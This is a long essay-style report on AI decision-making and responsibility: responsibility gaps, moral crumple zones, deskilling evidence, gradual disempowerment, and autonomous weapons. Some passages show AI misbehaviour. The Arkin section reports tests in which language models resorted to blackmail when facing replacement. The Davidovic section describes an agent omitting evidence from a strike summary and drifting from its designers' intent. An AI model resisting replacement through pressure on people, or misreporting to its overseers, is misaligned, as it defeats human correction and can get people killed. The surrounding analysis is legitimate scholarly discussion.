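Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* places responsibility for what these weapons do in the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility among many people. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. A general who agrees to this knows what she is taking on, so it's fair to hold her to it. But her agreement can only oblige her to resign or face the victims' families, not make her guilty of something she didn't do.

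### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher himself later argued that some responsibility gaps are good, namely those that arise in tragic choices, where every option fails somebody. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator can have excellent reasons for her choice and still feel that she wronged the patient who died, and other people may blame her too.

The doctor could persuade herself that the choice wasn't tragic, or decide and live with the regret. She could also pass the decision to someone else, but then that person suffers, as social media moderators do when they look at horrible pictures so that other people don't have to. Danaher suggests passing it to a machine, which presumably feels nothing. This relieves the doctor only if nobody traces the blame back to her, so the arrangement depends on the responsibility gap.

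He limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable machines, and he doesn't want people to hand over so many choices that they stop developing moral judgement. Tossing a coin would sometimes do as well, he says, but it can't take into account the many considerations involved in dividing a health budget.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to tell the machine what matters, for example whether a younger patient should come first. That person makes the tragic choice once, for thousands of patients. Danaher concedes that programming can make such trade-offs more visible, but replies that a system that hides how it weighs them may sometimes be better. This would be hard on a dead patient's family, who would not learn who set the priorities or what they were. It would also help managers who only want to avoid criticism. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes discussing openly beforehand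 whether the choice really is tragic.

### A careful office and a wrong decision

Now suppose the benefits office did everything properly. It tested the machine on thousands of old claims, published the error rate and kept checking the results, but the machine still refused the woman.

The harm in this case can't be traced to anyone's carelessness, because nobody was careless. Tigard's reply covers it, but only gives the claimant a reason to stop looking for a culprit. Danaher welcomes responsibility gaps when a choice is tragic, but his argument doesn't apply here. The claimant met the conditions for support, so her claim had a right answer and the choice wasn't tragic.

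The view that the deployer is responsible covers her case if "responsible" means answerable. The office chose to use the machine knowing its error rate, so the office should explain the error, compensate her and try to prevent the next one. It is harder to argue that the office deserves blame, because the machine halved the number of mistakes. A blank cheque would work in much the same way, by naming in advance the person who must answer for the machine's errors.

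The woman would be in nearly the same position if a conscientious official had made an honest mistake. Few people would want to punish that official, and the office would still owe her the money. Harm without a culprit can therefore also happen when people decide, and it doesn't by itself show that a person should have decided her claim.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, a network of ethnographers.

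Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. According to Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), the Airbus was about three and a half hours into a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand, which they had little training to do at that altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept, then came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

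Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. They had manual control during the last few minutes, so the crash isn't a pure case of people being blamed for something they couldn't affect. But Elish argues that blaming only the pilots hides what the designers and the airline contributed. The designers and the airline had built and run a system that did nearly all the flying, then handed control to the pilots without warning at the most confusing moment.

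The hurried official who reviews hundreds of the machine's decisions a day is a purer case. Her name is on the refusal, and an inquiry can more easily find out that she clicked "approve" than how many files her manager gave her that day. Sparrow raised a similar worry about fighter pilots who rely on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it's unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting.

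### How much choice an overseer needs

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how software that narrows an overseer's options affects how responsible they feel. They analysed data from 274 people who had watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Simulated AI support left some participants all six actions and limited others to four, two or one by disabling actions it classed as unsafe. It always left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

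Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and had less influence on the outcome. The differences between having two, four and six actions were not significant. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change with the number of actions. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility either, but its results include a significant difference between one action and six.

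Correct decisions also increased only when participants had a single option. In this experiment, the design that prevented the most crashes also made the overseer feel least responsible. Participants could still reject the one action offered, but hardly anyone did, and being able to reject it didn't make them feel as responsible as those who had a real alternative.

The participants weren't trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. No choice could have saved the drone in the last video, yet people with several options felt more responsible than people with one. An employer could exploit this by giving reviewers just enough choice to make them accept the blame.

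### Doctors who answer for the decision

This argument is now most active in medicine. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary that two doctors, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses, but argue that doctors must still own treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes.

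Their main reason is that treatment often has no single correct answer. Suppose guidelines recommend an immediate operation for an 80-year-old man who wants to wait two months so he can dance at his granddaughter's wedding. Waiting may be good care for him, but if he dies in the meantime, somebody has to answer for departing from the guidelines. Parsons and Rodman define the doctor's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

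They add that a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". Vallor and Vierkant similarly argue that the real gap between people and AI is vulnerability. But having something to lose can also make a doctor's decisions worse. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient.

Parsons and Rodman also write that a doctor really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. Many hospitals will struggle to meet this condition. A doctor who accepts the software's recommendation because the waiting room is full doesn't own the decision by this standard, and if the hospital blames her anyway, she is in a moral crumple zone.

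### Owning an outcome without deciding it

A hospital's medical director may let software read routine scans by itself. She chooses the software, decides which scans it may handle, monitors its errors and can switch it off. If it misses a tumour, she can tell the patient what happened, apologise, arrange compensation and change the system. She can do this without having read the scan, just as a hospital can answer for a junior doctor's honest mistake. She would deserve blame if she had ignored warnings about the software.

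So a person can be responsible for an outcome without making the decision, provided she has power over whatever made it, which the director has and the hurried reviewer lacks. She must also face consequences that she will notice. A director who answers for 50,000 scans a year may come to treat compensation as a running cost, while a doctor who expects to see the patient again has a more personal reason to be careful.

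If the software had sent the man who wanted to dance at the wedding straight to surgery and he had died, his family would ask why nobody had waited. An answer like the director's, "Our system is right 95% of the time," would not be good enough, because it isn't about him. Somebody needed to find out what he wanted and take it into account.

The person responsible need not always be a doctor. The patient bears the risk, and if he understands it and chooses for himself with a machine's advice, the decision is his. Parsons and Rodman's argument is strongest for patients who are unconscious, confused or too frightened to choose, or who would rather not choose alone.

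The woman who lost her benefits needed less than this, because her claim had a right answer. The head of the office could take responsibility for the mistake without having decided her claim himself, if he could reopen the claim, pay what she was owed and get the machine changed. He would not be taking responsibility if he could only tell her that the computer had refused her.

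## What do people lose when they stop deciding?

The head of a benefits office can correct a wrong refusal only if somebody there still knows how to assess a claim. If a machine has decided every claim for ten years, the staff may have lost that skill. Comparing a person with a machine on a single case won't reveal this loss, because it builds up over thousands of cases.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that comes from leaving a task to a machine. According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), experienced doctors may forget how to do such a task because they no longer practise it, and new doctors may never learn it.

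### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI makes doctors lose skills comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, using it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

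| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI help.

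The study can't prove that AI caused the fall. The trial randomised days rather than doctors, so all 19 doctors used the AI and there was no comparison group without it in the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could be the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this time could make a large difference.

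The doctors' results with AI are another reason for doubt. In twenty earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that the AI made up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues go further and suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits, because the doctors working without it had been deskilled too. But a simpler explanation is that fewer of the patients had adenomas that winter, which would lower both figures. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, and these are the more dangerous kind.

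### Evidence since then

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

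Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. AI may therefore cause a lapse of attention that wears off. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors gained practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

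Other experiments suggest that AI can stop people from learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults to solve fraction problems. Some had help from GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. In an experiment with 585 people, those given the AI solved 71% of these three problems and the others solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the less determined people may have been the ones who asked for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on an earlier test.

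The people with AI had probably missed some practice or lost patience with working things out, since 15 minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a similar trial by Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with an AI assistant scored 50%, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill an engineer needs to check an AI's work.

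The article also describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than ten years. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their experience is closer to what might happen in the benefits office than anything a three-month study can measure. There is no long-term evidence on AI yet, and Sánchez concludes that the medical studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

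### When a lost skill matters

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few people in rich countries could feed themselves from a small farm, and Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, calls this sort of loss "partly a good thing" because it frees people for other work. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at operations and problem-solving, despite fears that calculators would harm their skills. But habitual users of satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years.

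A hospital can also gain overall from a tool that deskills its doctors. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients. With AI they find them in 34%, but without it they now find them in only 22%. If the AI works on a share p of days, the average is

34p + 22(1 − p)

which is above 28 whenever p is more than a half. A hospital whose AI works on 99% of days is far better off, even though its doctors are worse on the remaining 1%.

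This calculation assumes everybody knows when the AI isn't working. But a model can fail without warning, as the sepsis model in Michigan did, and only someone who can do the task is likely to notice. Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' hand skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 needed those abilities when the autopilot disconnected.

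People lost little by giving up mental arithmetic, because calculators are almost never wrong and another calculator can check the answer. Losing a skill matters more if the machine can fail without anyone noticing, or if people value using the skill for its own sake. Both may be true of moral judgement.

### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people can lose their skill at making moral decisions too. She follows Aristotle, who thought people become just by doing just things, much as builders learn by building. An official who decides many cases and sees what follows learns to notice that a claimant is too ashamed to mention his drinking, or that an exception would be unfair to the next person in the queue. If a machine decides those cases, the official loses that practice and may judge worse in situations where no machine can help her.

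Keeping a person on the loop doesn't remove the risk. Vallor (2013) makes this point in *The Future of Military Virtue* about soldiers who supervise autonomous systems. It seems to apply equally to an official watching a screen of refusals, since she gets little practice in making decisions herself.

Green compares moral skill with flying. He says airlines use the autopilot for the dull parts of a flight so that pilots keep their skill at take-off and landing. People could likewise let machines handle easy moral decisions and keep the hard ones for themselves. But Flight 447 got into trouble while cruising, which the autopilot normally handled, and beginners learn from easy cases. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that one narrow skill may wither because people always hand over the same task first. It finds no sure way to prevent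 this, since people will often have good reason to hand over that task.

There is little direct evidence for Vallor's argument. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that writing on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual. Officials also get much of their moral practice outside the office, by bringing up children or falling out with friends. And an official who refuses 40 claims in a day by applying a savings limit isn't practising much moral judgement to begin with.

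In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. Suppose an official sees at once that a refusal is cruel, but her office has abolished the procedure for reopening claims. She still has her moral skill but can't use it. This kind of loss would be easier to repair, because an office can restore a procedure faster than it can train a generation of officials.

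The comparison with mental arithmetic has an important limit, because the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on whether anybody can still add. People can check whether an exception was fair only by using moral judgement, their own or somebody else's, so if that judgement declined everywhere, they might not notice.

### When calculation replaces judgement

Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum worry about people's standards as well as their skills. In an MIT Sloan Management Review article based on a 2021 academic essay, they argue that relying on machines could change what people count as moral. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, for whom judging means considering the social and historical context and imagining how things might turn out, which requires both empathy and reasoning. A machine calculates from data instead. They fear that as calculation takes over,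 people will stop treating what is "right" as an ethical question and will equate it with whatever result is mathematically "correct".

Suppose a hospital ward is deciding whether to send home an 84-year-old widow who lives alone. The nurses used to ask whether it was right to send such a patient home. Now software estimates each patient's chance of returning within 30 days, and the ward discharges anyone below 8%. At first the nurses treat the estimate as one consideration among others. Ten years later, a new nurse who says a similar patient is frightened of her stairs may seem mistaken, because the patient's risk is only 6%. The ward no longer has a way to take her fear into account, though nobody decided that it doesn't matter.

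This could certainly happen, but it doesn't require AI. Hospitals have used targets and cut-offs for decades. Calculation can also improve people's moral views. For example, researchers had to count to discover the racial bias in the algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The danger Moser and her colleagues describe depends on whether people keep arguing about what the number should measure or forget that somebody chose it.

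### Advice from a few models

People also hand over decisions about their own lives. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" more loosely than this report does, to mean adopting an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking or thought. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and follows its advice with little thought has delegated in this sense, even though she carries out the decision herself.

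Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that this could spread a model's values. Models pick up preferences from their training and from companies' design choices, and researchers have measured consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used ones. Users who take the advice as neutral information may adopt those preferences without knowing it. Friends have leanings too, but these vary from friend to friend. Suppose 10 million people ask the same model whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, and its slight preference for independence changes 2% of their decisions. That would shift 200,000 decisions in the same direction.

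Decisions may also become more alike. Experiments on creative work have found that AI can improve each person's stories or ideas while making different people's work more similar. If everybody tries the same solution, society is less likely to discover a better one. People's behaviour then becomes training data for the next models. Even if developers filter out machine-written text, they can't remove AI's influence on what people think and do.

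Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno grant that AI advice has benefits. It can bring expertise to people who can't afford a lawyer, improve decisions that would otherwise be poor, and suggest options people wouldn't have considered. It could even make decisions more varied. For a poor person who uses AI instead of a doctor, the fair comparison may be with getting no advice at all, rather than with a rich person who uses AI alongside a doctor.

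They also admit that nobody knows how common this kind of delegation is. Most studies record whether people say they use AI or would be willing to, but not what they do with its advice. How far values spread will depend on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models are, and whether users get advice elsewhere.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people could lose control of machines even if they were in principle free to correct them. A machine may act so fast that the damage is done before anyone sees what is wrong. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop the car. If people can't intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

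When machines act too fast for people to intervene, people can still keep some control by deciding beforehand when the machines should stop, at least for dangers that somebody has foreseen. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, with computers doing much of the trading. No committee could have met in time, but an automatic rule paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

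### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control slowly, while every individual decision looks sensible. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and cooperation.
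2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Competition pushes organisations to use it, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in others, until people can no longer recover their influence.

A government today needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. If it treats them badly enough, workers strike and soldiers may disobey. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If a government got most of its revenue from automated companies, and machines did most of its office work and policing, people could still vote, but they would lose the other ways of making it listen. Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap describes how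 workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to the whole of society.

No single step has to look dangerous. A town lets software decide parking appeals because it is quicker. The tax office lets it choose whom to audit because it catches more fraud, and a minister lets it draft regulations because her officials are overworked. Each change might pass every test of accuracy and fairness. The companies that profit from automation can then spend more on lobbying for it, while voters form their opinions with the help of those companies' chatbots. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) adds that people who hand over enough decisions may lose the ability to make them, and would then find it harder to take them back.

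### Control through law and ownership

An obvious objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that they confuse doing the work with being in charge, since people can control things without deciding every case. Shareholders own companies they don't run, and voters dismiss governments without reading planning applications. People could own the machines, tax what they produce and reserve voting and lawmaking for humans, while software decided matters such as parking appeals.

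One reply is that law and ownership also need somebody to enforce them. A share is valuable only as long as courts and police protect the shareholder, and the argument is about what happens when courts and police no longer depend on people. Most people also own very few shares, so ownership would protect only a minority unless governments spread it more widely.

Still, institutions serve some people they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have considerable political power in many democracies, because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. So the fourth step of the argument is too strong if it means that institutions serve people only when they need them. But retired people live among workers who care about them and whom the state still needs, and there is no precedent for a state that needs hardly anyone.

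Oil provides a partial comparison, since it lets a government raise money without taxing its people much. Some oil states have given their citizens money but little say in government. Norway, which had strong courts and elections before it found oil, stayed democratic. This suggests that law can keep a government answerable after it stops needing people's taxes, if the law is already strong. But Norway still needed its people to run the country, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need them for that either.

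Another objection is that AI could make people more powerful. A citizen with a good AI adviser could understand a budget, challenge an official or organise her neighbours far more easily than she can now. That would slow or reverse the process if ordinary people's advisers served them faithfully and were as good as those used by governments and large companies. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion is a forecast that depends on such countermeasures failing.

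People have sometimes taken decisions back from machines. In August 2020, Ofqual's algorithm lowered many students' exam grades. Students protested, and within days the government let them have the grades their teachers had predicted if those were higher. Public pressure worked, but it also mattered that teachers had already judged their students' work. If schools had left that to software for years, the government would have had no human judgement to fall back on.

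## May a machine decide to kill?

Weapons that choose their own targets are the hardest test of whether some decisions should stay with people. Nobody can reverse a killing, whereas an office can reopen a benefits claim that a machine wrongly refused. But if a machine would kill fewer civilians than a soldier, insisting on the soldier would mean more civilian deaths.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

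The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the laws that protect them, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" once somebody has switched them on (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*). A drone that a pilot steers from another continent doesn't count, however advanced it is, because the pilot picks the target.

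Some autonomous weapons are old and cause little controversy. American warships have carried a gun called Phalanx since about 1980. It can detect an incoming missile by radar, classify it as a threat and shoot it down without waiting for an order. A missile may arrive within seconds, so nobody could approve each shot in time. An object flying at a warship that fast is rarely anything but a missile, and a missile has no crew to kill.

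Now suppose an army sends a drone over a town with instructions to attack enemy fighters for the next six hours. A man on a roof is holding something long and thin. Whether he is a fighter depends on what he is doing and why. Even if he is one, the laws of war protect him if he is badly wounded or trying to surrender. The ship's crew and the drone's operators have both delegated a decision, but the drone's requires far more judgement.

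Missile defence sometimes requires judgement too. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet.

### The case for a human decision

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made one of the most influential arguments against autonomous weapons in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that the laws of war already implicitly require human judgement. Under these laws, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge that enemy tanks will cross tonight, and a dozen civilians live beside it. There is no common unit for measuring the harm to the civilians against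 the advantage of stopping the tanks, so somebody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

Asaro added an argument from human rights. People have a right not to be killed without good reason, and he thought that whoever overrides this right must first consider whether killing is justified. A machine can carry out a procedure, but in his view that isn't the same as considering the question. He concluded that nobody may give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a person has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

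That standard may be stricter than the one the law sets for ordinary weapons. An artillery officer who shells an enemy position doesn't consider each soldier there, and may not know how many there are. The law requires her to judge the attack as a whole. She could arguably do the same with an autonomous weapon, as long as she knew roughly what it would hit.

The ICRC's main objection to autonomous weapons is that users probably won't know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander can't weigh the harm to civilians against the advantage of an attack if she doesn't know where the attack will happen. The ICRC thinks AI makes this worse, especially AI that can respond differently to the same input.

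Its "two-tier" proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people directly. Armies could still use others, with limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These rules could allow a gun that shoots down missiles near a ship for an hour, but they would prohibit the drone hunting fighters over a town because it targets people.

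The ICRC would prohibit even a reliable autonomous weapon if it targets people. That part of its proposal rests on an ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. In a 2018 report on ethics and autonomous weapons, the ICRC connected this objection with human dignity and argued that how people die matters as well as whether they do. On this view, a machine that kills a man because its sensor readings match a pattern hasn't recognised him as a person.

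A shell fired from 20 kilometres away can't recognise its victim either, so the argument from dignity seems to condemn much of modern warfare. The argument is more convincing when a soldier can see the enemy. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear shot at a man running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at fascists, but he didn't fire, because such a man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The law would have let Orwell shoot, and a machine that followed it perfectly would probably have killed the man.

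Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons because nobody may be to blame for what they do. Other objections are that they can't act for moral reasons and that lethal decisions are irreversible, which is the encyclical's concern. None of these depends on machines making more mistakes than soldiers.

### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army helped fund, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

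Arkin thought robots would have several advantages over human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is clear that a stranger is hostile. It doesn't panic or want revenge. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it, who might then behave better.

People under stress also tend to see what they expect. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew believed they were under attack and reported that it was descending towards them.

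Arkin proposed giving robots an "ethical governor", software that checks every intended attack against rules based on the laws of war. If the robot selected a vehicle parked beside a hospital, the governor would block the shot. He didn't claim that such robots were ready, and he later supported a moratorium on using them until they met the required standard. But he thought the standard should be the conduct of human soldiers, and that machines that did better could save civilian lives.

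The governor can apply a rule correctly only if the robot has interpreted the scene correctly. A rule against shooting people who surrender won't protect them if the robot mistakes a white shirt on a stick for a weapon. Even if the robot has no desire for revenge, the general who decides how many civilian deaths to allow may still have one. And a robot that never acts from anger may also never refuse an order, whereas soldiers refused orders during the Moscow coup of 1991.

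Arkin's assumption that machines have no instinct for self-preservation is also less secure than it was in 2009. He was thinking of robots that follow programmed rules. Language models learn from human writing, and in Anthropic's tests some resorted to blackmail when an executive planned to replace them. The tests don't show that the models felt fear, but a weapon that acted as if it were afraid would still lose the advantage Arkin had in mind. How closely a machine imitates people could therefore affect how safe it is to delegate killing to it.

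### The evidence that would settle it

Evidence could in principle settle Arkin's claim. Researchers would need to compare how often soldiers and machines attack people they shouldn't in similar situations, and have independent investigators establish who the victims were. An army could start by leaving every decision to fire to soldiers while recording which targets the software would have attacked, then have outside investigators examine both sets of choices.

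There seems to be no published comparison of this kind from a real war. Armies keep most of the necessary records secret, and often can't establish afterwards whether a dead man was a fighter. If soldiers spare someone the machine would have attacked, investigators may never find out who he was, just as nobody knows whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come to court. Tests away from the battlefield are easier to run, but a real enemy will try to fool the machine, for instance by dressing fighters as farmers. There have also been few cases to study. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had been used only in select instances.

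The ICRC doubts that new technology will make wars cleaner, because civilians have suffered widespread devastation in the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent years. This is a good reason to distrust advertisements for new weapons, but it doesn't refute Arkin, because people still chose most of the targets in those conflicts and decided how much harm to civilians to accept.

Even a lower error rate might not save lives. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 10 of every 100 attacks, and machines do so in 5 of every 100. If the machines are so cheap and quick that the army makes 300 attacks instead of 100, wrongful deaths rise from 10 to 15. Arkin's argument is about the error rate, but the danger to people living in the war zone also depends on the number of attacks.

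### What the officer doesn't see

Most armies that use AI to find targets say that a person still decides whether to attack. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this person may have very little left to decide. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. She is concerned about software used in the early steps to merge information from drones, satellites, intercepted messages and patrols.

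Systems that merge such information already exist. Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, combines data from thousands of sensors into one picture and can recommend actions. There is no public evidence that it relies on a language model. But Davidovic expects armies to use agents based on language models for this work, because these agents can pursue goals that nobody programmed in advance. For example, a commander could tell an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and the agent could search the video for a scrap of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

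Davidovic identifies four useful features of such agents, each of which also takes something away from the people in charge:

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when to send another drone for a closer look and when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation.** If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides whether the reports agree.
- **Pursuit of goals.** It breaks an order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as the situation changes, so it may end up pursuing something the commander didn't quite intend.
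- **Memory.** It may remember that tree shade once changed the colour of a certain vehicle, and accept a less certain match next time.

Suppose an officer sees a recommendation to strike a house where four men have been loading metal tubes into a truck. The summary rates the threat as high and includes two clear photographs. An old business directory lists a plumber at that address, but the AI agent that wrote the summary classified the entry as out of date and left it out. The officer carefully reviews everything on the screen and approves the strike. She has plenty of time and the final say, but the agent made the decision that mattered when it left out the directory entry.

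Davidovic compares this with a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owned the right kind of gun, but not that a video gives him an alibi. If the prosecutor charges the innocent man, the main explanation is what the officer withheld, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic's proposed minimum standard for human control is that a person's judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation for the attack.

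One objection is that commanders have always depended on other people to choose what they see. No general reads every intercepted message, and a human analyst can also leave out the plumber. But the analyst has judged the evidence, and the general can ask why. An AI agent can also give reasons, though they may not be what produced its choice. Another objection is that some merging of data involves little moral judgement. If radar puts a truck at 45 miles per hour and a camera puts one at 38, working out whether they are the same truck is much less troubling than working out whether the driver is a fighter.

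Defenders of these agents might also say that people exercise judgement when they design and test the system, or when they monitor it as it runs. Davidovic replies that an agent which keeps revising its plans can move so far from its designers' intentions that those intentions no longer explain what it does. She also thinks people couldn't follow so many decisions in real time without help from another AI, which would itself have to interpret the evidence.

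She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic because armies want them too much. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US military promised to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She recommends better testing and some limits that are not left to a language model to interpret. For these agents, she calls a human sign-off "little more than window-dressing" that distracts governments from measures that might work. Her advice is uncomfortable for campaigners because an army could obey a rule requiring human approval of every strike and still let software determine who is killed.

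### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. The directive exempts some systems from these reviews, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

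The word "appropriate" allows for the difference between a missile-defence gun and a drone over a town, which a single rule for every weapon would miss. But it also lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the Pentagon is expanding this kind of warfare and set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

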